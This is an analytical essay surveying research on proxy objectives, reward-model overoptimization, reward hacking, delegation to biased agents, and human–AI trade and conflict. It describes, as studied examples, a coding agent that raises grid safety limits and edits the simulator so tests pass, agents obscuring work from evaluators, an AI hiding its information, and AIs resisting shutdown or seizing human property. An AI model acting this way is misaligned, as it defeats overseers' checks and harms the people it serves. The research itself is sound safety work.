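Suppose that being more capable means getting further along the direct route. Once the proxy passes 10.3, a more capable robot leaves users worse off than a slightly weaker one would. It leaves them worse off than having no robot only once the proxy passes about 13.2, when the robot has already made 88 per cent of the gain in the proxy that it could ever make. Someone who checked only whether users were better off than at the start would not notice a problem until then.

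Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in Theorem 1 that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to raise its proxy. This may not be a disaster if the minimum is tolerable.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an incomplete proxy leads to disaster. For every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which means roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or unacceptable. Then whichever attributes the proxy leaves out, the robot will eventually push utility down to any given level, provided that at least one of those attributes can fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary, because without it someone could write an incomplete proxy that the robot maximises while utility keeps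 returning to an acceptable level.

The condition holds in the common case where each additional unit of an attribute adds less value, relative to the resources it uses, than the one before. For example, a family may need its first loaf of bread to survive but gets little from a fiftieth, which goes stale.

The size of the loss depends on how far the unmeasured attributes can fall. If they can't fall below zero, users of the recommender lose about a fifth of what they started with, rather than suffering the unlimited loss in Theorem 2. The theorem also assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. If unhappy users closed the app, ad revenue would fall along with well-being, so the robot would have an incentive to maintain well-being. Many businesses treat their customers tolerably for this reason.

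The theorem covers proxies that leave an attribute out, not proxies that give it too little weight. If the robot's objective gives diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the outcome for people ends at about 19.0, up from 18 at the start. On the direct route it peaks at about 19.8 before falling, so a slightly weaker robot would have been better. In this example, the robot leaves people better off than at the start if the two neglected attributes get more than about 35 per cent of their proper weight. This supports Grace's view that small errors in an AI system's values may be tolerable, at least for errors of this kind.

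### How much information a safe objective needs

In the recommender example, the designers could notice the problem and add well-being to the objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that such corrections will not be enough for a sufficiently capable agent, because there are too many bad outcomes to exclude in advance, even though designers can exclude any single one.

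They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent achieved them. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. In the model, each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1, and the agent has a proxy reward that contains some information about the true one. The agent knows its environment and chooses the behaviour with the highest expected proxy reward.

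Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two reference points. The first, the contemporary value, is the best average result from behaviour chosen with no information about the environment or what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second, the primordial value, is the best average result from a capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random scoring rule for its camera images might rearrange the world to get the highest-scoring images. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between these two values. This definition is broader than the word suggests, because if the threshold is set as high as the contemporary value, any result worse than the fallen robot's counts as a catastrophe.

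Marklund and colleagues also give the example of a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most cuts happen because a safety system shuts something down when a reading gets too high, so the agent raises the safety limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The number of power cuts falls until there is a huge blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably not get a single change accepted.

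Theorem 1 of the paper puts a lower limit on the information that the proxy must contain if the agent's results are to stay above the threshold:

I ≥ (1/p) · D(t ‖ f)

Here I is the number of bits of information that the proxy contains about the true reward. The threshold is t, and the floor f is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D measures how different two biased coins are if one lands heads with probability t and the other with probability f:

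D(t ‖ f) = t·log₂(t/f) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − f))

The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. In the formula, p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome.

With an invented threshold of 0.5 and floor of 0.01, D is 0.5·log₂(50) + 0.5·log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.3 bits. The requirement then depends on p.

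| Attainability | Information needed | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| One in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the designer gives the agent a list of safe outcomes and tells it to take the first one it can achieve. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the agent will have to check about a million entries on average, so the list has to be long.

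The result depends mostly on p. Lowering the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises D only from 2.3 to 5.6 bits, but lowering p by the same factor makes the requirement a hundred times larger. Nobody has measured p for a real agent, and some plausible values make the task easy. If p is one in a million, the requirement is 290 kilobytes, about the length of a short novel. A requirement of 290 gigabytes would be about a million such novels.

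Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers. In their model, an outcome is a record of everything the agent will observe, and they estimate that specifying one might take terabytes. They also think a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. Terabytes are hard to justify as an estimate of D, because D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. In the simplest version of their model, a floor of 0.01 means that one outcome in a hundred is safe, and picking out a safe one takes only about seven bits. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

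Theorem 1 also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good doesn't help predict whether another is. Human preferences aren't independent in this way. For example, someone who learns that people dislike being poisoned with arsenic can infer that they would also dislike being poisoned with cyanide.

Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same reward, but different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell, and the agent can attain a cell by attaining any outcome in it. If a cell contains a million outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one of them is attainable is about 63 per cent. The requirement then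 drops from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four.

They reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, grouping them leaves the requirement at 2.3 million bits. They call this an extreme form of the assumption and leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work. The extreme form seems wrong for the outcomes people care about most. There are countless ways for the world to carry on much as it did yesterday, and an agent that cannot achieve one of them can usually achieve another. If such outcomes belong to one cell, p is close to 1 and the formula requires only a few bits. The formula gives a minimum, so a few bits would not guarantee safety, but the theorem would no longer show that safety is impractical.

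The theorem therefore shows that a fixed objective can be dangerous in a world where preferences have almost no pattern and each outcome is hard to attain, but not that our world is like this.

### Too little capability and too much

The third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, is about an agent with limited capability. The agent balances earning proxy reward against staying close to the best behaviour available to someone with no information, and a number λ sets how much weight it gives to the proxy. According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy and some λ above zero will together produce better results than having no information. The only conditions are that the number of options is finite and that there is some chance the uninformed behaviours differ in how good they really are.

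Under the conditions of Theorem 1, a weak agent is useless but harmless, a moderately capable one can help, and a very capable one causes a catastrophe unless its proxy contains enough information. But the third theorem shows only that a suitable λ exists. It doesn't provide a way to find λ or to predict the size of the benefit, which could be tiny.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, describe a different way for capability to become harmful. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work, but its evaluators measure only some of them. The agent cares partly about the evaluation and partly about what its principal wants. Wang and Huang prove that the principal ends up worse off than under the best possible division of the same effort. When the qualities are equally hard to improve, the agent puts too little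 effort into the unmeasured ones. In the 1990s, economists reached a similar conclusion about human employees.

This proof does not support the harm claim, because its baseline is the best attainable outcome. Suppose two qualities matter equally to the principal, and each equals the square root of the effort the agent puts into it. If the agent gives the unmeasured quality half the weight it deserves, it will put 80 per cent of its effort into the measured quality and 20 per cent into the other. The principal then gets about 95 per cent of the best possible result, whatever the agent's capacity for effort. If that capacity doubles, the principal's result improves by 41 per cent. Capability always helps here because the agent is adding something new, whereas the recommender takes attention away from things people already have.

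Wang and Huang also consider agents that use tools. An agent can use each tool, and each pair of tools, well or badly, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluators who can check five qualities per tool would cover 91 per cent of the qualities for 10 tools and 10 per cent for 100.

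Wang and Huang also conjecture that there is a "capability trap", though they have not proved it. They suppose an agent can spend some effort making its work harder to evaluate, like a contractor who buries the important figures in a thousand-page report. While the agent is fairly weak, it gains more by doing better work, so extra capability helps the principal. Above some threshold, it gains more by confusing the evaluators, and the principal's welfare may then fall as capability rises, even though the agent's goals have not changed.

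The conjecture assumes that evaluators do not cover more of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable. Wang and Huang call this assumption plausible but not undeniable. It could fail in the cases that matter most, because bigger contracts sometimes bring better auditors. Wang and Huang also have not shown in general that the agent's gain from confusing its evaluators overtakes its gain from honest work only once. Even if the threshold exists, they claim only that welfare *may* fall above it.

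### Agents that got better at the wrong task

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported an early experiment that directly compared stronger and weaker agents in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid and insulin doses for a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine proxy objectives, each wrong in a different way, trained agents on them, and also scored the agents on the true objective. Their main measure of capability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

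| Simulation | What was wrong with the proxy | Did larger agents do worse on the true objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No |
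| Epidemic | No weight on political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, without a sudden change |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and its proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway then never had to brake, so average speed went up, but the passengers on the slip road were stuck and the average commute became much longer. The behaviour changed abruptly as the networks got larger, so someone who had watched only the smaller ones would have had little warning.

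Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true objective were positively correlated in most of their cases, including some in which larger agents did harm. The correlation model does not allow for harm when the correlation is positive. The two objectives matched for most of what agents ordinarily did, but not for the unusual strategies that the larger agents found.

Two of the five harmful cases depend on a debatable choice of true objective. In the epidemic, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital admissions and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as worse because early restrictions may be unpopular. In the diabetes simulation, the larger agent lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin. Many patients would prefer this treatment, but it was worse for a patient who cared only about the expected cost.

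The four harmless cases matter as much for the harm claim as the five harmful ones. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting, larger agents generally flew better and also scored more points in the real game. Training time also mattered. In another test on the same game, an agent first improved on the true objective and then got worse as it trained for longer on a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying.

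### Optimising against a model of human preferences

For language models, the proxy is often a reward model. Developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the reward model to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this adjustment goes too far.

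Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models in two ways and checked the results with the gold model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

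With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the original. The gold score R followed these curves closely:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks when the reward model picks the best of about 150 answers and returns to its starting level at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data from up to 1,000 answers, then tested it by predicting results for up to 60,000.

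Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing.

Gao and colleagues' findings on language model size do not fit a simple version of the harm claim. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, partly because it was better to begin with. But it did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The harm in these experiments came from more optimisation rather than from a larger model. The experiments covered only two sizes, so they are weak evidence about much larger models.

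Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and an answer with a proxy score of 6 has an expected gold score of 3. The expected gold score is lower than the proxy score, but it still rises with it. For the gold score to fall, the reward model's errors must be larger or more frequent among the answers it scores highest.

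Later work has found the same curve in other settings. Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that over-optimisation persists across all three approaches.

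*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) is the largest recent follow-up. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to each. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data, but Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This rule accounted for at least 97 per cent of the variation when the labels were accurate, and about 95 per cent when a third of them were wrong. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

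They also prove an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the permitted divergence from the original behaviour, and p is now the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37 per cent, so 500 times as much evidence about what people want makes little extra optimisation worthwhile.

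In Aouad and colleagues' theoretical construction, the gain levels off as K grows and never falls, because the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons. An answer that appears in no comparison gets an average score, so there is no reason to choose it. Real reward models, however, sometimes give high scores to answers unlike any in their training data, and an optimiser will find those answers. This suggests that the danger comes partly from proxies that overrate unfamiliar answers, not just from proxies with too little information.

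In other recent results, the proxy score rises while true performance stays roughly flat, rather than rising and then falling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the model learned to sound more like a lawyer, and the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a similar case in which changing the prompt raised a system's score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The system had copied the expected vocabulary and was no more accurate at identifying defects.

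The same paper reports that Khalaf and colleagues found four possible curves in 2025. True quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Which one occurs depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the answers that optimisation selects. A proxy that scores every answer ten points too high does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

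All these experiments compare different amounts of optimisation for a fixed proxy, which is close to what the harm claim is about. They support the claim for some proxies at high levels of optimisation and count against it for others. The gold models are only stand-ins for people, so real users could start to become worse off at a quite different level of optimisation.

### Stopping early, changing the objective and limiting impact

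If quality rises and then falls, an obvious remedy is to stop at the peak. Developers commonly do this by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests letting K grow in proportion to the logarithm of pM.

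Aouad and colleagues could see where the gold score peaked and choose that point, but outside an experiment developers usually see only the proxy, which keeps rising. Pan and colleagues tried to detect trouble without using the true objective, by comparing each agent's behaviour with that of a smaller, trusted agent. They tested several detectors on five tasks. Each of the three detectors with reported scores fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

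Another remedy is to forbid the agent to change anything outside its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the agent keeps every unmeasured attribute constant, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain for people. But this restriction can rule out most of the possible gain. In the recommender example, diversity stays at 4 and well-being at 8, so the agent can only balance revenue and engagement at about 3.2 each. True utility rises from 18 to 18.3, when 20 was possible. It is also unclear how to tell an agent to preserve things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried penalising any large change to the world, but that also penalises beneficial changes, such as curing a disease.

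People can also update the objective while the robot is running. If the robot wastes no resources and moves slowly enough, the designers can tell it to raise the attributes that people currently value most relative to the resources they take, then revise the list before the robot goes too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each step improves the outcome until the most valuable attributes are equally worth raising. The slow pace is essential because, if the robot could destroy a great deal of one attribute for a trivial gain in another before anyone reacted, the safest choice would be to switch it off at once.

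Updating works best when combined with limited impact. At each step, the designers name the attribute most worth raising and the one least worth keeping, and the robot gives up some of the second to raise the first, leaving the rest unchanged. In the recommender example, it first trades well-being for revenue until both are about 5.8, which brings true utility to 19.7. It then trades revenue for engagement until both are 5, and finally well-being for diversity until both are 5. After these three rounds, the robot has reached the best state, with a utility of 20, although its objective never covered more than two attributes at a time. The designers still had to know how much well-being was worth compared with revenue, which they had found difficult to measure.

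Marklund and colleagues also recommend continual updating. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns anything about its environment, so the agent cannot treat the present state of the world as evidence of what people want. A new housekeeper can tell from a carefully arranged shelf that the owner would mind her rearranging it. An agent that learned this way would start with more information than its designer had written down.

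Developers have begun to build reward models that change during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A language model could exploit this for as long as the scoring stayed the same. The proposed system updates the reward model using information about the language model's internal state, so that no fixed pattern keeps getting high scores. The survey of reward hacking reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

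This assumes that people can still change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not obstruct people, but a sufficiently capable recommender might have the same reason to protect its goal as Omohundro's chess-playing robot does.

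## Delegation, trade and bargaining with a more capable agent

People seldom try to change the values of those they deal with. A driver who knows nothing about engines takes her car to a mechanic who mainly wants her money, and she is better off if he is good at his job, even though his aims differ from hers. Cases like this are the best evidence against the claim that a more capable agent with non-human values makes outcomes worse for humans. But the driver can also take her car elsewhere, and she can sue the mechanic if he refuses to return it. If her gain depends on these powers, the example may not apply to an agent capable enough to take them away.

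### A better-informed agent with a bias

Suppose a couple want to extend their house. The right size could be anything from 0 to 100 square metres, and they have no idea which. Their architect knows the right size but likes big buildings, so if they leave the decision to him, he adds extra space. In the standard economic model of this problem, the couple's loss is the square of the error, so an extension twice as far from the right size is four times as bad.

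Sizes here are fractions of 100 square metres, and b is the architect's bias, the amount he adds. If the couple decide alone, their best choice is 0.5, and their average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the architect decides, he always misses by b, so their loss is b². They therefore gain by delegating if b² is less than 1/12, or b is below about 0.29. An architect who adds 20 square metres would reduce their loss to 0.04, while one who adds 40 would raise it to 0.16.

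For any given bias, the couple lose less when the architect knows more. Suppose he has to estimate the right size, his error has variance v, and he builds his best estimate plus b. The couple's average loss is then v + b². With a bias of 0.4, it falls from 0.243 if he knows nothing to 0.16 if he knows everything, though they would lose even less without him. The harm claim is false of this architect, because his values differ from theirs and making him more capable only helps them.

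The couple could also hire the architect but forbid anything over 60 square metres, which lowers their average loss to about 0.075, slightly better than deciding alone. The best limit is 1 − b, and with it delegating is better than deciding alone for any bias below 0.5. People who can refuse some of an agent's choices can therefore benefit from delegating to agents with a wider range of values. But if the architect can persuade the builders to ignore the limit, the couple's average loss goes back up to 0.16.

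Xu (2024), *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies a similar choice, but the biased agent is a human and the machine only makes predictions. The child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, for example, uses an algorithm to score reports of maltreatment. A social worker may have information about a family that the algorithm lacks, but investigations take effort, so he may carry out too few. Xu proves that letting such an agent decide is strictly better for the principal only if his information could lead him to either decision and the principal, if she had that information, would always make the same decision as he does.

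An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Investigating is worth 7 to the service if the child is in danger and −3 if not, and dropping the case is worth 0. The service therefore wants an investigation whenever the chance of danger is above 30 per cent, but the social worker wants one only above 60 per cent. For one report, the algorithm estimates a 70 per cent chance of danger.

| What the social worker finds out | Chance of danger, given what he finds | Value if he must decide | Value if the service may decide instead |
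|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 65 or 75 per cent | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A moderate amount | 50 or 90 per cent | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| A lot | 10 or 90 per cent | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The moderately informed social worker does harm because he drops the case when the chance is 50 per cent, whereas the service would have investigated. When he knows a lot, he drops it only when the chance is 10 per cent, and the service would drop it too.

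Xu proves that both patterns hold generally. A better-informed agent never hurts a principal who is free to decide herself, but can hurt one who has to delegate. A more biased agent never helps the principal in either case. Xu suggests that laws requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, can force principals to delegate.

The freedom to refuse protects a principal only if she knows when to use it. Xu assumes the principal knows the agent's preferences and the quality of his information. If the service mistook a moderately informed social worker for a well-informed one, it would let him decide and get 3.0 instead of 4.0. People could easily make this mistake with an AI system that understands more than they do.

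Xu also finds that a principal sometimes gains by making the algorithm less accurate, because a vaguer prediction can keep a biased agent choosing what the principal prefers. This works only if the agent can't get the missing information elsewhere.

### Facing a better-informed opponent

In the cases so far, only one party acts at a time. When both act, information that one gains can change what the other does.

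In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a girl hides a coin in one hand and her brother wins if he guesses which. He wins half the time by guessing, but 70 per cent of the time if he manages to peek in 40 per cent of the rounds. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, credit a 2008 paper by Pęski with the general rule that a player in a zero-sum game does better when her own information improves or her opponent's gets worse. The claim that a more capable agent makes outcomes worse for humans is most secure when the agent's values are directly opposed to theirs, as in a zero-sum game.

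When the players want exactly the same outcome, however, giving one of them better information cannot worsen the best result they can achieve together, because they can always ignore it. If one of two rescuers gets a better map, for example, the pair can still search as before. Whitmeyer's *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) reports that Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya worked out in 2010 which kinds of information raise this best result. Players may still fail to reach it, since even well-aligned agents can coordinate badly.

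Most dealings between people are somewhere in between, and there the better-informed side can lose. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of two firms that make the same product. To put numbers on it, suppose that production is free and the price is 12 minus the total quantity. If neither firm sees the other's choice before setting its quantity, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's choice before making its own, the first makes 6 units, knowing that the second will then do best by making only 3. The first earns 18 and the second earns 9.

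If the second firm were an AI and the first were human, the AI's better information would help its human rival, although each would like to take the other's customers. Buyers would gain too, because the price falls from 4 to 3. Both gains depend on the first firm knowing that the second is watching. If the second firm looked in secret, the first would still make 4 units and the second would still respond with 4. This fits a 1991 result by Neyman, which Whitmeyer also reports, that extra information cannot hurt a player as long as the others don't know she has it. An agent in the second firm's position would therefore have a reason to hide how much it can see.

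Bertschinger and colleagues prove that such losses can arise in almost any game. Unless the allowed changes are restricted, some small change will give a player more information and leave her worse off. They also give conditions under which all players would gain if they all knew less.

Learning more before consulting a better-informed adviser can leave people worse off. In Whitmeyer's model, a sender knows the truth and a receiver acts on the sender's message. If the receiver does some research first, the sender may reveal less. When there are two possible truths, research always helps the receiver, provided that she cares about the message only for what it tells her. With three possible truths and three possible actions, research can leave her worse off, even if she and the sender settle into the pattern of behaviour that is best for her.

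No general rule therefore covers an agent whose values partly overlap with human values. Its better information may help or harm people, depending on who acts first and what each side knows about the other.

### What trade is worth to the stronger side

Trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or 100 meals, while a human can make 1 chip or 5 meals. The AI has a use for both, perhaps because it employs people who need to eat. For each meal it makes, the AI gives up one chip it could have made in the same time, while the human gives up only a fifth of a chip. Economists say that the human has a comparative advantage in meals.

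If they trade at half a chip per meal, the human can sell the 5 meals she makes in an hour for 2.5 chips, when she could have made only 1 chip herself in that time. The AI gives up 2.5 chips for the meals instead of the 5 it would have given up by making them itself. She gains 1.5 chips and the AI gains 2.5, for a total of 4. If the AI bargained her down to the lowest price she would accept, it would gain nearly all 4 chips, but it could never gain more than that.

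Now suppose that the human needs her land to make the meals, and that the same land would yield the AI 10 chips an hour. Seizing the land is better for the AI than any trade, unless the seizure costs it more than 6 chips an hour. *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* gives a similar condition, under which theft is worthwhile if the value of the property minus the cost of stealing it exceeds the value of anything the human might produce with it. Comparative advantage explains why trading with her is better for the AI than ignoring her, but not why the AI should limit itself to those two options when it could also seize her land.

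What happens as the AI becomes more capable depends on what it gets better at.

| The AI can make in an hour | Cost of a meal to the AI | The most it can gain from an hour of her work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chips or 100 meals | 1 chip | 4 chips |
| 1,000 chips or 1,000 meals | 1 chip | 4 chips |
| 1,000 chips or 100 meals | 10 chips | 49 chips |

An AI that becomes ten times better at both making chips and cooking gains no more from trading with the human than before. If it also becomes ten times better at using land, her land is worth 100 chips an hour to it instead of 10, so it has much more reason to seize the land. If the AI improves only at making chips, her cooking becomes far more valuable to it, and she could earn almost 50 chips an hour. Trade is then clearly better for the AI if her land is still worth 10 chips an hour, but seizure is better if the land is worth 100. More capability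 leads the AI to trade with her if it raises the value of her work faster than the value of what she owns.

She could also lose out even if the AI steals nothing. Suppose she rents her land and the AI offers the landlord 10 chips an hour for it. At the original price of half a chip per meal, she earns 2.5 chips an hour and cannot match the offer. A neighbour who owns her own land can accept the 10 chips an hour and stop working. Secure property rights therefore protect people who have property, but someone with only her labour to sell may not earn enough to live on.

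### Law in place of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people worry too much about what AI systems will want. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. Most people would want a place where they could find work, buy good things cheaply and not fear robbery, and few would choose by looking up a survey of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks that we should choose our future robots in the same way, and prefer capable ones that obey the law, because what robots want matters little if they mostly get it by trading.

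Hanson accepts that people may eventually have few skills to offer. He compares this stage to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner needs her neighbours to respect her savings, even if they have no use for her labour. In a vast and rich economy, a modest amount of property could pay for a comfortable life.

Different values can even be an advantage. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another of Hanson's posts, argues that someone who loves sea views should hope her rich neighbours prefer mountains, because they will compete with her less for houses on the coast. The harm claim doesn't account for cases like this, in which a capable agent is easier to live with because it wants something else. But different values help only if the two sides don't also need the same land and energy.

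AIs would have a reason to respect human property if the same law protected them from one another. In the land example, seizure brings the AI at most 6 chips an hour more than the trade most favourable to it. Suppose the AI already owns property that yields 10,000 chips an hour. Robbing a human might lead other AIs to stop trusting it or to start stealing too. If that gave it more than a 0.06 per cent chance of losing the property it already owns, the robbery would not be worth it.

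Sharing a legal system with AIs protects people only if AIs cannot make a law that leaves people out. Humans respect one another's property but not that of gorillas, and European settlers had secure title to land they had taken from its earlier inhabitants. Hanson's readers raise a related objection, that the law must be able to stop anyone from concentrating power. If a single AI controls everything, it has no rivals whose trust it needs to keep.

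Another reader points out that if we can build robots that value obeying the law, we can presumably give them other values too. This makes the contrast between law and values less sharp. A robot that obeys the law for its own sake shares one human value, and one that obeys only from fear of punishment will stop when it has nothing to fear. Hanson could reply that respect for the law is easier to secure than all human values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he argues for contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep certain loyalties. He thinks enforcing these contracts would be easier and safer than trying to prove that AI systems, and all the systems they build, will always have benign values.

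Yudkowsky takes the opposite side in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he answers the objection that space is big enough for an AI to spare the Earth. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was $170 billion at the time, is about $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault will not give you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He also denies that comparative advantage will save people, since it did not save horses from being sent to the glue factory.

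This comparison supports Yudkowsky less than it seems to, because Hanson's argument relies on property rights, not gifts. Although Arnault does not give strangers $77, he does not steal it from them either. If the law treats the sunlight that falls on the Earth as belonging to the people there, they only need the AI not to take it. But Arnault would face a police force far stronger than he is if he stole, whereas no human police force could restrain the system Yudkowsky describes. Hanson therefore needs other AIs to restrain it, and they need a reason to do so on people's behalf.

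In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) try to specify when peace would be in the interest of both humans and AIs. They model the two as players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. The AIs have goals that partly conflict with human goals, can anticipate what humans will do, and are roughly as powerful as humans, within a wide margin. In each cell of their table, the first number is the humans' payoff and the second is the AIs'.

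| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking no matter what the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 from peace. Salib and Goldstein think this is roughly the situation under current law, which treats AI systems as property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80 per cent, so the AI has a reason to resist. Threats of punishment would not deter it, because it already expects the company to shut it down.

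Their first proposed solution is to promise AIs basic protection, for example against arbitrary shutdown. If humans gave AIs 1,500 of the 5,000 they would get from exploiting peaceful AIs, the AIs would have a reason to stay peaceful. But if the 5,000 in the table were 3,999, no transfer would work. Humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs peaceful, leaving themselves at most 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they could get by not exploiting the AIs. The AIs might also doubt the promise, since any protection leaves humans with less. And if humans expect AIs to grow stronger, they have a reason to attack while they still can.

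Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract can't prevent a war, because nobody would be left afterwards to enforce it. But contracts can secure small exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer drug, and many such exchanges could be worth more than winning a war. If peace brings each side an extra 100 a year from trade, and each values a payment 4 per cent less for every year it has to wait, the trade is worth 2,500 to each side in total. That raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 5,500, which is more than the 5,000 a side would get by attacking a peaceful opponent.

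With these numbers, neither side wants to attack first if it expects peace. But attacking is the best response to an attack, since it brings 1,000 instead of 0. Mutual fear could therefore start a war that neither side wants. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can help by giving everyone a shared expectation of how the others will behave.

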